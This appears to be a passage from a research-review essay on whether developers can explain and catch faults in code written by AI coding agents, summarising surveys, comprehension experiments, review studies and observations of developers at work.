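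Developers have far less than 33 hours for this. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*. The median respondent spent 6–10 hours a week on review, enough for 1,800 to 3,000 lines at 300 lines an hour. *What are code reviews even for?* (Houck, 2026) reports that developers would ideally spend about 7% of their time on review. In a 40-hour week, that is about 2.8 hours, or 840 lines.

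A developer who wants to keep the rule at such volumes has to reduce the amount of code that needs reading. Willison (2026) quotes another programmer, Mario Zechner, who advises developers to limit each day's generated code to what they can review and to write the architecture by hand. Willison doubts that writing by hand is the best remedy, though he agrees that developers need a new balance between speed and thought.

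Easy code generation can help here if developers use it to improve readability, for instance by asking for a plainer version of code that already works. They can also have the agent write out its design first and reject the design if it makes no sense. *A literature survey of the quality economics of defect-detection techniques* (2016) collected older research in which inspecting a design cost about half as much as inspecting code. In *The Code Nobody Reads* (2026), Osmani withdraws his earlier advice to review every generated line, but he still wants some review of every change and a person who owns the decision to ship it.

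### Who judges the explanation

The model so far depends on developers honestly reporting whether they can explain the code. In Willison's form of the rule, they are the only judges, and they benefit from saying yes. A yes saves the payment developer 2 hours today, while most of the harm from a double charge would fall on customers and support staff. If the developer bears a tenth of that harm and does all of the extra work, the harm from a serious fault must reach 2,500 hours, rather than 250, before following the rule benefits them personally. The temptation to say yes also grows with each failed attempt, since someone who has already thrown away two versions badly wants to understand the third. Developers can also wrongly say yes without being dishonest, because people readily overrate their own understanding.

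Workplaces can add to the pressure. In the survey by Newman's team, 41% of respondents felt pushed to review faster at least half the time. One developer said of colleagues that "they want an approval, they don't want a review", and another said they had to merge three pull requests a week.

Having developers explain their code in writing for a reviewer is a check that takes little effort. In about 15% of the Cisco reviews, developers annotated their code before review, and reviewers then found hardly any defects. The investigators read 300 of these reviews and concluded that the developers had mostly caught their own mistakes while explaining. They doubted that the notes had made reviewers less careful, because reviewers still argued with the notes and looked at other parts of the code. But those developers had written the code themselves, and an agent can now write both the code and the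 notes.

A stronger remedy is to have independent auditors make the judgement instead of the developer. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) propose this for companies that develop the most advanced AI in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*. The auditors would pick a piece of work and question the people responsible for it, at short notice and without letting them use AI to answer. If the team could not explain an important part, it would have to pause any release that depended on the work until it had fixed the problem. To keep people candid, a failure would not count against them in performance reviews.

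Auditors would need to examine only a sample. If a share *x* of a team's work would fail an audit, the chance that *n* random audits find at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *x*)ⁿ. A 99% chance takes 17 audits if a quarter of the work would fail, and 90 if 5% would. Seventeen ninety-minute meetings of three people take about 77 person-hours, plus the auditors' preparation, and the number of meetings does not grow with the number of lines of code.

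Sampling leaves most changes unexamined. An audit programme could reveal that a team no longer understands its payment code and still miss the sixty lines that charge customers twice. It could then affect those lines only by making developers study their code more carefully in case somebody asks about it. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and relied less on automation, but they have not yet tried the audits.

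## Experiments on how well people understand code an agent wrote for them

Many people cannot fully explain even code they wrote by hand. Auditors and reviewers can therefore conclude little from a developer's poor explanation of an agent's code unless they know how well developers explain hand-written code.

### Explaining code one wrote oneself

For *Students Struggle to Explain Their Own Program Code* (2021), Lehtinen, Lukkarinen and Haaranen questioned adults on an introductory course in Finland about programs they had just submitted. The study took place in autumn 2020, before AI coding assistants were widely available. The first exercise was to write a function that joins the name of a musical note to a pitch number. Nearly all the students could name the function's two inputs, but a third could not say where their values came from when they tested the function. Of the 72 students whose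 function passed every test, 27 got at least one of the three questions wrong. For a later exercise on loops, 20 of 66 did. About half of the 33 students who reached an exercise on responding to button clicks failed a question about it.

Some wrong answers came from students who had trouble expressing themselves in English or had mixed up two terms, so a student who fails to explain code may still understand it. Still, students who answered everything correctly after the first exercise went on to earn a median of 98% of the points in the next four chapters, compared with 50% for those whose code worked but who had answered something wrong. After the loops exercise, the difference was smaller and could easily have been chance.

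Lehtinen, Seppälä and Korhonen (2023) generated deliberately simple questions from each student's working program in a follow-up course for engineering students, but 27% of the students got at least one wrong (*Automated Questions About Learners' Own Code Help to Detect Fragile Knowledge*).

The results suggest that the share of sound code a person can explain, *s* in the earlier formula, is below 100% even without AI, though experienced developers would surely do better than these beginners. A team that strictly applied the rule to hand-written code would sometimes have to discard it.

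### Building a game with an agent or with hints

*(Im)Paired Programming* reports the most direct test of whether people understand code an agent wrote for them. The researchers asked 54 computer science students at two American colleges to build a web game, a variant of noughts and crosses on a five-by-five board. A randomly chosen half used an agent that edited their files directly. The other half used a chatbot that could not see their code and gave only general help and snippets of a few lines, so these students had to write the game themselves. Both tools ran on GPT-4.1, now an old model.

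The students had up to 50 minutes and did not know that questions would follow. They then answered twelve questions that a language model had generated from their own code. They could not look at the code, apart from any snippets in the questions.

| Type of question | Agent users | Chatbot users | Effect size (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of these names occur in your code? | 70% | 79% | 0.59 |
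| Which of these two equivalent snippets is yours? | 59% | 96% | 1.87 |
| What is this piece of code for? | 63% | 86% | 0.83 |
| What would happen if this piece changed? | 74% | 75% | 0.03 |

The effect size is the gap between the two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores, and 0.8 conventionally counts as large. Agent users averaged about 67% across the four types of question, and chatbot users averaged about 84%.

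The widest gap is in memory. Agent users could barely recognise their own program, scoring close to the 50% that guessing would give when choosing between two snippets. The rule does not require developers to remember code, because they can look at a diff while explaining it. The question about purpose is more relevant because students could see the code when they answered it, and agent users still did much worse.

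The last row fits least well with the view that agents damage understanding across the board. The groups scored about the same on these questions, which are the kind that would expose the double charge in the payment code. A typical question asked what would happen if the game's status line had a different identifier from the one the script looks for. (It would never update.) The researchers suggest that these questions may have been too easy, or that agent users understood how the game behaved without understanding its code. The groups were also so small that a real gap of 15 percentage points could have gone undetected.

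Agent users had more code to understand because they had finished more of the game. Their main script averaged 125 lines, compared with 83 for chatbot users. But the gap in comprehension remained when the researchers controlled for how complete each game was.

Differences in programming skill were also harder to see in the games built with the agent. Among chatbot users, students who had done better on a preliminary programming quiz built better games. Nearly all agent users built good games, but the weaker programmers still understood theirs less well. A reviewer therefore cannot infer from a good diff that its author understands it, and has to ask the author.

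### Extending the game without the agent

After the questions, the students had 20 minutes to add a new way to win, coloured symbols and a reset button. This time everyone used the chatbot. Those who had used the agent earlier scored about 4 percentage points higher than the others, a difference that could easily have been chance.

The researchers used a statistical model to split this near-tie into opposing parts. Starting from a more complete game raised the agent users' scores by about 18 points, and understanding it less well lowered them by about 20. Neither factor accounts for the remaining 6 points or so in their favour. The researchers assigned the tools at random but not the students' level of understanding, so the 20 points are an association and may partly reflect other differences between students.

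If the estimate is roughly right, a team can lose understanding without noticing any loss of output, at least at first. The agent users' head start came from code that already worked. That head start would help less with a later change mostly unrelated to what the agent built, while their weaker understanding of the program would still slow them down. The experiment was too short to test this.

### Habits that went with better understanding

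The researchers also recorded how the 27 agent users wrote their prompts and how they dealt with the agent's edits.

| Habit | Students | Average comprehension |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting again, which accepted the last edit automatically | 6 | 61.5% |
| Rejecting an edit or changing the code by hand | 15 | 66.1% |
| Accepting all edits with one click | 20 | 66.4% |
| Accepting edits file by file | 7 | 77.7% |
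| Asking the agent to explain the code | 6 | 63.5% |
| Copying the task description into the prompt | 25 | 65.4% |
| Reporting faults for the agent to fix | 5 | 69.2% |
| Describing the change in technical terms | 9 | 74.3% |

Each student counts towards every habit they showed at least once, so the groups overlap heavily. The seven who accepted edits file by file had also done better on the preliminary quiz (71%, against 60% for those who let edits through automatically). Adjusting for this did not reverse the pattern, but with so few students the result is only suggestive. Even the file-by-file group scored below the chatbot users' average.

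Among students who used an agent, those with shorter scripts understood them better, which is some support for asking agents for less code at a time. Those whose scripts had fewer comments also understood them better. This is surprising if comments are meant to explain the code, but the scripts with more comments may have been more complicated. The researchers did not assign anyone to receive shorter or plainer code, so better programmers may have been the ones who asked for it.

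Students who rated their own understanding higher tended to score higher on comprehension. With both groups combined, these ratings accounted for about a third of the variation in scores, though part of this link comes from the difference between the two groups. Students' ratings of how easily they could extend the code accounted for about a fifth of the variation in how well they extended it.

One agent user rarely reviewed the agent's edits, despite expecting this to be "detrimental in the long run". Chatbot users understood their code better, but they wanted to use the agent on future tasks more than the chatbot (3.9 versus 2.7 out of 5).

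### Code that is neither one's own nor a stranger's

The agent and chatbot users worked on separate versions of one game, so the experiment could not compare how well the same person understands different kinds of code. Oertel and colleagues made that comparison with 35 students, university staff and professional developers. Each participant wrote one short Java method by hand, wrote another with a chat assistant, and read only the task description for a third. The researchers then planted faults in all three methods, using a ready-made solution for the third.

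Participants found 88.5% of the faults in code they had written by hand, 80% in code they had produced with the assistant and 66.9% in code they had never seen. After adjustment for differences between people and tasks, each fault took them about 33, 42 and 87 seconds respectively. So people who have prompted for code and got it working know it less well than code they wrote themselves, but much better than a newcomer does. This supports projects that require the sender of a pull request, as well as the reviewer, to explain it.

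Memory helped here too. Participants said they had remembered the original code for 59% of the faults they found in hand-written code and 34% of those they found in assisted code. Because a planted fault changes something that used to work, the code's author can find it more easily than a fault that was there from the start, as in the payment code.

Only 12 of 33 participants rated their understanding of the hand-written code higher than that of the assisted code, and 18 rated them equally. The ratings were informative, since participants who rated themselves one point higher on the five-point scale took about 20% less time per fault. But ten participants admitted to checking the generated code only superficially, and one described the procedure as "tests pass, zap, done." Screen recordings showed no obvious increase in checking to make up for the code participants no longer wrote themselves.

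The assistant cut the average programming time from nearly 25 minutes to under 15, and searching the assisted code for faults took only half a minute longer. For a single short method, the time saved outweighs the extra time spent searching. Several participants expected the difference in understanding to grow with the size of the task, and seven said they ask for smaller pieces of code for this reason. The assistant was a fairly small open model, Qwen3-32B, with its reasoning mode switched off.

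### Learning a library with or without AI

Developers also need to understand the tools that AI-written code relies on. The payment developer could not explain the reference numbers without knowing how the card company's service treats them. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether people still pick up this kind of knowledge when an AI helps them. They did the work at Anthropic, which makes Claude Code.

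The researchers recruited 52 freelance and professional developers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two small tasks with Trio. Half of them, chosen at random, could use a chat assistant based on GPT-4o that could see their code and write complete solutions on request. All the participants then took a quiz on Trio without AI. According to Anthropic's summary, they knew that a quiz was coming, but the researchers encouraged them to work as fast as they could.

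The AI group averaged about 50% on the quiz and the others about 67%. The AI group's average was therefore 17 percentage points lower, or about a quarter lower in relative terms, though Shen and Tamkin describe this as a 17% reduction. Their paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points. The effect size was 0.74, nearly as large as for the question about purpose in the game experiment. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but this could have been chance.

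The gap was largest on questions about debugging and smallest on questions about reading code. This is probably because people without AI ran into more errors, a median of three against one, and had to work out what caused them. Five of Oertel's participants similarly thought that their own programming mistakes had helped them see where faults might be. If this is right, people learn much less from reading an agent's finished code than from working through errors themselves, even if they can follow every line. The breakdown by question type was not in the original analysis plan, so it needs repeating.

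The quiz tested participants' knowledge of the Trio library rather than their ability to explain the code they had just produced. A developer who already knew Trio might have lost little by letting the assistant write the code. The result matters most for developers who use agents to work with unfamiliar tools, who are also the most likely to receive code they cannot explain.

### Six ways of using the assistant

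From screen recordings, Shen and Tamkin sorted most of the AI group into six patterns.

| What participants did | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then left the writing to the AI | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had the AI check or repair the code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Had the AI write the code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
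| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

Generating code first and then asking questions to understand it is very close to what the rule requires of people who choose to study the code rather than discard it. The two people who worked this way scored higher on average than the group without AI, and took only four and a half minutes longer than those who had the AI write everything.

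But two people are far too few to rely on, and they chose the method themselves. They may have been unusually curious, or quick learners who would have scored 86% anyway. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, raises the same problem in a review of such studies. In several of them, people who asked an AI for explanations later did better without it than people who asked for finished answers, but again the participants had chosen how to use it.

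The best evidence that the way people use AI affects what they learn comes from trials that randomly assigned people to different ways of using it. Fan describes a trial by Bastani and colleagues of about a thousand high-school mathematics students. An ordinary chatbot improved the students' practice work but lowered their later unaided exam scores by 17%. A version that gave hints instead of solutions improved practice work even more and did no detectable harm to exam scores. However, the trial covered school mathematics, and students received hints before they had an answer, whereas the rule asks developers to understand an answer they already have.

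### Whether asking the AI for explanations helps

The two experiments' results on explanations seem to conflict. In the Trio study, the people who both generated code and asked questions about it did best. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, the six agent users who asked for an explanation scored 63.5%, lower than users of any other prompting style, although their background knowledge was slightly above average.

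The two groups were probably doing different things. Requests for explanation made up under 5% of the game builders' prompts, or roughly one per person, and in the published example the participant asks the agent to explain the whole project first. Someone who asks that at the start may be lost, and learns little about code the agent hasn't written yet. In the Trio study, 21 of 25 participants asked for at least one explanation, so asking alone did not distinguish the high scorers. The two who scored best asked their questions after the agent had written the code, to check their own understanding.

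A third experiment, described below, fits this interpretation. Among participants who had unrestricted use of an AI, those who could later repair their program had asked an average of 4.2 explanatory questions, such as why the AI had used a particular function, compared with 0.4 among those who could not.

The rule should therefore let developers question the agent while they study its code, and require them to explain the code without its help only afterwards. That requirement may be hard to enforce. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the second, about a quarter still did despite a stricter warning, and some of them also used it on the quiz. The main study used screen recordings to prevent this, but a written explanation on a pull request has no such check.

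### Requiring an explanation before accepting the code

In all the programming studies covered so far, participants chose how hard to try to understand the code. Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts*, required some participants to explain it. The 78 participants were students and recent graduates of coding courses who knew basic JavaScript but had no professional experience with React, a library for building web pages. They had 90 minutes to build a course timetable application. One group worked by hand, another used an AI freely, and a third used the same AI with an "Explanation Gate" that required these explanations.

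Whenever the AI's code was about to enter a file, the gate blocked it until the participant explained the code's logic. A second model, GPT-4o, scored each explanation from 1 to 5. Passing required at least a 3, for which participants had to explain how the parts of the code worked together and why. Participants who scored lower got guiding questions from the model and tried again.

Afterwards, the researcher took away the AI and inserted a fault into each participant's application. The fault made the application show a student's new course as saved before the server had confirmed it, so the course could vanish when the page reloaded. Participants had 30 minutes to find and fix the fault.

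| Group | Working features | Building time | Repaired the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 65% | 88 min | 18 of 26 (69%) |
| AI without the gate | 92% | 48 min | 6 of 26 (23%) |
| AI with the gate | 89% | 65 min | 16 of 26 (62%) |

The gate made building about a third slower and the applications slightly less complete, but more than twice as many people could repair them. With 26 people in each group, the true difference in repair rates is plausibly between about 14 and 63 percentage points, and is unlikely to be zero. This result is the strongest experimental evidence for requiring explanations.

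The experiment probably overstates the gate's benefit, though. Participants faced the question "How does it handle state updates?" every time they reached the gate, and the later fault was in how the application handled state updates, so they had in effect practised for the test. A fault in something the gate's questions never covered, such as a missing permission check, would have been a fairer test. Participants also learned about their code from the gate's guiding questions and spent more time thinking about it. Sankaranarayanan concedes that the interruption, apart from the explaining, may have contributed.

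Participants needed an average of 2.4 tries to pass, and 62% of the rejected answers merely repeated variable names or the wording of the prompt. Many would presumably have accepted their own first answer under Willison's version of the rule, in which people judge themselves. Most of the group found the gate annoying at first, but 64% of those who repaired the fault said the gate was the only reason they had known where to look.

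An earlier trial was less encouraging. *Exploring the Design Space of Cognitive Engagement Techniques with AI-Generated Code* (Kazemitabaar, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compared seven ways of making students engage with generated code, in a trial with 82 students. One technique required students to answer three to five questions about the code before using it. When the students later had to write similar programs without AI, no technique produced a statistically significant improvement over receiving the code with an explanation. The trial had only ten or eleven students per technique, so it could have missed a substantial benefit. The researchers estimated that they would have needed 153 students.

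The explanation requirement was also weaker than in the later trial, because students saw the correct answer after three failed attempts and could then continue. Students who had to work out each step of the solution before seeing the corresponding line had the highest average score, 58%, against 32% for those who were just given the code. If a larger trial confirmed this, it would be a reason to agree on a design with the agent before it writes anything, rather than explain the finished diff.

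Both trials studied learners, and the tasks took at most a couple of hours. Experienced developers may gain less from a compulsory explanation, since they already understand much of what they read. But current agents can produce far more code at once than the models in these trials (GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet), so there may be more for experienced developers to miss.

Neither trial let people discard code they could not explain. Sankaranarayanan's participants had to keep trying until they passed the gate, and none of the other experiments told anyone to throw unexplained code away. The closest behaviour was in *(Im)Paired Programming*, where 15 agent users rejected an edit or changed the code by hand. They understood their programs no better than those who accepted everything with one click. But the figures do not separate rejections from manual changes, and students could have rejected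 edits for other reasons, such as an edit breaking the game.

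## Experiments on whether people catch faults in agent code that looks right

Oertel and colleagues and Sankaranarayanan both planted faults in people's programs, and the participants knew there was something to find. A developer who gets a finished diff from an agent doesn't know whether it contains a fault and first has to decide whether to look for one. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) recreated that situation in *Looks Fine to Me*, using an agent whose code was sometimes wrong.

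The researchers first interviewed 12 regular users of AI about times when they had accepted its work without much checking. One became careful again only after an AI cited an article that didn't exist, which the user said "snapped me out of it". Another paid little attention to what an agent was doing "unless it is not working". The experiment therefore compared faults that caused a visible failure with faults that did not.

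### Six short tasks

The results cover 36 people aged 19 to 35. Six rated themselves beginners in Python, 23 intermediate and seven advanced. Each used a coding agent to write six short functions for tasks such as merging class timetables and totalling members' bills.

In two of the six tasks the agent's code was correct. In two more it failed the automated tests, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the remaining two it had a silent defect that broke one of the written requirements. Participants had to pass the tests before handing in their code, but the instructions stated that the tests covered only basic functionality. Participants could reread the requirements, edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. Each of the two rounds had one task of each kind, and participants saw their first-round results before starting the second.

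### The billing defect

In the billing task, the function had to calculate each member's total by adding approved charges, subtracting refunds and ignoring cancellations. The agent's code ignored refunds as well. If a member paid $40 for a class and then got the $40 back, the total should be zero, but the function would return $40.

The tests still passed, and a participant who reran the supplied example would not necessarily have seen anything wrong. Someone who tested a cancelled charge would have checked a real requirement but missed the fault, because the code handled cancellations correctly. The only test that would expose it was one with a refund, and the participant then had to realise that $40 was the wrong answer, correct the code and test it again. Participants could also find the fault by reading the code and comparing how it handled refunds with the requirement.

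Nine of the 12 people who got this defect resolved it, the best result for any task. The worst result was one in 12, for a function that merged overlapping classes in the same room. The agent's code also merged back-to-back classes because it used "less than or equal to" instead of "less than". The overall success rate therefore depends heavily on which faults the researchers planted, and it is not an estimate of how many faults developers catch at work.

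### High confidence in defective code

Participants resolved 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome, or 39%. They resolved 27.8% in the first round and 51.4% in the second. Beginners resolved 16.7%, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. The beginner and advanced groups were small, but the pattern is consistent with the task requiring programming skill. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

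After each task, participants rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that their code met all the requirements. They chose 4 or 5 in 34 of the 43 cases (79%) where they had missed or failed to fix a silent defect. Their average confidence was only slightly higher when they had resolved the defect (4.30 against 4.12 in the first round, and 4.22 against 3.94 in the second). After they saw the first-round results, their average confidence on these tasks fell only from 4.17 to 4.09, a difference that could easily have been chance.

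This is a problem for any test that developers apply to themselves. If participants had handed in code only when their confidence was at least 4, they would have held back only nine of the 43 defective programs. That is only slightly better than the overconfident developer in the earlier invented example.

Nobody in this experiment had to explain the code, though, and confidence is a poor substitute for an explanation. The experiment therefore doesn't directly estimate the share of faults that explaining code would catch. One participant recalled accepting code after running the tests, despite having understood "the expected output but not all of the implementation". Willison's golden rule would have stopped that person if they had applied it honestly.

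### Where checking broke down

Dissanayake and colleagues looked for the point at which checking failed in each silent-defect task, using participants' messages to the agent, the examples participants ran and their edits to the code.

| Stage reached | Round 1 (36 tasks) | Round 2 (35 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required tests | 33 | 32 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 18 | 22 |
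| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 15 | 20 |
| Recognised the defect | 11 | 19 |
| Fixed it | 9 | 17 |

Participants fixed two further defects by inspecting and editing the code directly.

Very few participants skipped checking altogether, but in most failures their checks weren't relevant to the defect. In 23 tasks, they did only generic checks, such as rerunning an existing example or asking the agent to "check" its work, and in six they relied on the required tests alone. Together, these account for 29 of the 43 failures. In five other tasks, participants tested a plausible risk unrelated to the defect. In another five, they had evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it, and in the remaining four they recognised the defect but failed to fix it.

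One participant handled this better. Their function had to merge duplicate tags regardless of capitalization, so that "HIIT" and "hiit" became one tag. They noticed that the supplied example didn't test this, tested it themselves and saw the code fail. More tests from the agent could have exposed the same fault, but only if the participant knew which requirements those tests covered.

A developer who asks "did I check this?" can therefore nearly always answer yes. It is more useful to ask which requirement they tried to make the code violate, and what result would have shown a violation.

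Participants checked about as often in the second round as in the first, but their checks more often led them to recognise and fix defects. That improvement is unlikely to be due to chance, although the improvement at the two earlier stages could be. Some of the improvement may be specific to the experiment. One participant said that failing a task had made them suspect "a trap in the questions", and developers don't usually learn within the hour which of their last three changes were faulty.

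### Time spent and perceived thoroughness

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on silent-defect tasks that they resolved and 5.8 minutes on those they didn't. They must have spent some of the extra time repairing the code, so the difference does not prove that slower checking finds more faults. But they also spent 62% of their time not typing on resolved tasks, against 43% on unresolved ones, which would fit with more reading and thinking. Eye movements and heart rate did not reliably predict who would find a defect.

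Kaufman and Murali's assertion experiment is helpful here because nobody had to repair anything. Programmers took an average of 123 seconds to reject a wrong assertion and 97 seconds to accept one. For correct assertions, right and wrong answers took similar amounts of time. People seem to accept something plausible quickly but need longer to find what is wrong with it.

Dissanayake's participants also rated how thoroughly they had checked the agent's suggestions, and these ratings were more informative than their confidence. The ratings averaged 4.14 when participants had resolved a silent defect and 3.49 when they had not. Of the sixteen people who resolved one silent defect and missed the other, ten rated themselves more thorough on the task they got right, and only one less thorough.

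This is probably because the two questions require different kinds of knowledge. People can remember whether they reread the requirements or ran several examples, but they can't remember a fault they never noticed, so missing one gives them no reason to lower their confidence.

Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were useful only when compared with the same person's other ratings. When people felt more thorough than usual, they had generally spent longer and run the code more often. But people who rated themselves highly on every task had not measurably done more than people who gave themselves low ratings. A reviewer therefore can't learn much by comparing one developer's "I checked it carefully" with another's. Participants gave their ratings after finishing the task, so finding a defect may have made them feel thorough. Future experiments could ask for the rating earlier.

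### After a visible failure

Visible failures may make people more careful for a short time. When a silent defect came immediately after a task with failing tests, participants resolved it in 12 of 24 cases. When a task with correct code came in between, they resolved it in 1 of 11. The difference remained after adjustment for task difficulty, but the 11 cases came from just six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive rather than conclusive.

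Another reason for caution is that a warning that wears off would not explain how far the success rate fell. Participants resolved about 39% of silent defects that came before the visible failure in a round. The rate just after a failure was only somewhat higher, at 50%, but one task later it was 9%. If the warning had worn off, the rate should have returned to about 39%, not dropped to a quarter of that. Chance, or the particular six people, probably accounts for part of the gap.

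Even so, the idea fits what people said in the interviews. One person described checking an AI at first, then deciding to "let it do it" once it was doing a good job. If this is typical, better agents could make silent defects harder to catch, because the visible failures that remind people to check would become rarer. A team that keeps the rule would then need another reminder, such as questions from a reviewer, to check changes where nothing has visibly gone wrong.

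### Knowing what code does and knowing what it should do

These results don't necessarily conflict with *(Im)Paired Programming* and Oertel's experiment, where people's ratings of their own understanding were informative. Those ratings concerned what the code did. Dissanayake's participants instead had to judge whether the code met all its requirements, which they could get wrong even if they understood every line.

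In the billing task, someone could correctly explain that the function skips refunds, and reasonably rate their understanding as high, without remembering that refunds should reduce the total. In the five cases where participants produced evidence of a defect without recognising it, they could see what the code did but missed that it was wrong.

This suggests adding a step to the rule, in which the developer says what the task requires, without looking at the code, before explaining what each part of the code does. Otherwise they may mistake the code's behaviour for the requirement. In the payment example, a developer who started from "one charge per order" would be more likely to notice the late retry than one who started from the sixty lines. Nobody has tested this step, and it works only if somebody has thought of the requirement.

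People might catch more or fewer faults at work than they did in this experiment. One participant said that they would have put in more effort if the tasks had been more serious, so people might do better on code that handles real payments. Experts might also catch more, since most of the participants were intermediate programmers. But the functions were short and came with written requirements, while developers at work often face hundreds of lines and unwritten requirements, which could make faults harder to catch.

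### Explanations written by AI

An agent can supply an explanation with its code to help people judge it. Virk and Liu (2025) tested a favourable version of this idea in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*. Ten marketing and sales professionals judged an AI's solutions to eight data-analysis tasks. They never saw the code, only a plain-English account of what it did, which the researchers had corrected where it was inaccurate. A note on every task warned that the AI often made mistakes, and the three best performers earned a bonus. Participants also had to restate the AI's method in their own words before looking for flaws.

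Even so, they found no flaw consistently, and all ten missed some that could have led to bad business decisions. In one task, the AI had to find how much sales would rise if the company chose the best price between $800 and $1,200. It tried only $1,000, and half the participants noticed. In a second survey, with new participants and new solutions, eight of nine people noticed the same flaw when the account set out each step separately. When it also listed two alternatives to each step, only four of nine noticed it, possibly because the alternatives were technical and distracting.

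Participants noticed wrong steps more often than missing ones. Most overlooked that the AI had ignored holidays when explaining sudden peaks in sales, although people in marketing know that holidays matter. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing whether people who restate a method in their own words find its faults, and the result is discouraging. But restating an account one has just read is much easier than explaining code, and professional programmers would have knowledge that these participants lacked.

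Comments did not help the programmers in the experiment by Kaufman and Murali either, and accurate ones added about 20 seconds to each judgement. Comments that were true but incomplete raised people's confidence without making them more accurate. For a function that returns the items two lists have in common, such a comment might say that the result is sorted and contains only shared items, but omit that it must not contain duplicates. People judged 54% of assertions correctly with these comments and 63% with no comment, though this difference may be due to chance.

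Programming experience did not predict accuracy in that experiment, but it did in Dissanayake's, perhaps because Dissanayake's participants could run and repair the code. That gives skilled programmers more ways to use their skill than a yes-or-no judgement about a single line.

### Review comments written by AI

AI reviewers recommend whether to accept a code change and usually give reasons. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026) varied how much of the reasoning people saw. The 34 participants all knew Python, and about half were working developers. They accepted or rejected nine real pull requests of fewer than 55 lines, with reviews written by GPT-4o.

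| What participants saw | Average trust (out of 5) | Agreed with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 3.41 | 67% |
| Recommendation and list of reasons | 3.77 | 89% |
| The same, with detailed explanations attached to lines of code | 3.99 | 77% |

Adding reasons raised agreement with the recommendations by 22 percentage points. More agreement was good here because every recommendation matched the project's actual decision. That also means the experiment cannot show whether reasons help people notice bad advice or make them more likely to accept it.

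People trusted the AI most when they saw the detailed explanations, yet they agreed with it less often than people who saw only the list. The drop in agreement was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but participants' comments may explain it. Everyone who questioned the AI's reasoning had seen the detailed version. One of them thought the argument contradicted the recommendation and overruled the AI. A programming error paired some pull requests with some versions of the review more often than intended, so part of the differences may come from the pull requests.

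An older experiment, reported in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024), did include faults that the AI had missed. It compared 72 reviews by 29 developers, nearly all working professionals. The researchers planted problems in small programs, from duplicated code to logic errors. Developers reviewed some programs unaided and others with a review by ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4. The developers found a median of 50% of the planted problems either way. ChatGPT's reviews already identified 42% on average, so the developers who received them added very little.

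Developers given ChatGPT's reviews mostly concentrated on the lines it mentioned. They reported more problems in total than developers working unaided, but the extra ones were minor, and they were neither faster nor more confident. For a third set of programs, the researchers wrote reviews that identified every planted problem and presented them as the AI's work. Developers given these reviews reported nearly all the problems, but still took about as long as those working unaided because they had to check each comment against the code.

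Current AI reviewers are far better than GPT-4, so a developer who follows one today should catch more faults, but still risks missing whatever the AI misses. *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (2026), a study of 1.02 million pull requests, offers some sign that this problem persists with newer models. It found that AI reviewers had made review more efficient without improving its quality.

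Tufano and colleagues suggest showing reviewers the AI's comments only after they have submitted their own. Developers applying the rule could follow the same order, writing their own explanation of the code before comparing it with the agent's. If the two disagree, they could run the code to see which is right.

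## Studies and surveys of developers at work

Outside experiments, developers are free to discard code they can't explain. Researchers have observed how developers handle code written by AI agents, counted the pull requests that projects reject, and asked developers how much they understand of the code they approve.

### What developers do with an agent's changes

In *Sharp Tools*, Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues (2025) watched 19 Microsoft developers work on 33 real issues, mostly bugs and feature requests, in open-source projects they had contributed to before. Each session lasted about an hour. The developers used an early-2025 version of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They sent the agent 269 prompts and were satisfied with the final code for 16 of the 33 issues.

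The developers usually followed the agent's work as it happened. After it changed code, they reviewed the diff 67% of the time and the agent's written explanation 31% of the time. They rejected changes only 10% of the time, and went back to an earlier point in the conversation on 15% of the issues. They much preferred repairing code to discarding it, and 52% of their requests for code asked the agent to correct something it had already written.

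So developers rejected outright at most about one change in ten because they could not explain it. The true figure is probably much lower, since the rejections described in the paper had other causes, such as a wrongly altered function call or an edit nobody had asked for. Observers can readily see a rejection, but they learn much less about the reasons for it. Even when developers think aloud, an observer can't tell whether someone who scrolled through a diff could have explained it.

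The setting probably lowered the rejection rate too. Kumar and colleagues told participants to try the agent for everything, and expected that developers would give up on it more readily outside the study. Most participants were new to this kind of tool, and their employer was promoting AI.

Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025), in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, watched 13 developers with at least three years' professional experience use an AI agent on tasks they chose themselves. Nine worked in fields they knew and carefully reviewed every change the agent made. Three others, whose tasks were unfamiliar, let the agent lead and did not necessarily review its code. They kept some control by other means, such as refusing to let it install extra software or examining faulty behaviour with a debugger. The remaining developer did the programming himself and used the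 agent to explain a codebase he didn't know.

The paper's title therefore describes developers doing familiar work better than it describes developers in general. Three people is a very small sample, but they read the code least where they were probably least able to explain it, and the rule requires the opposite.

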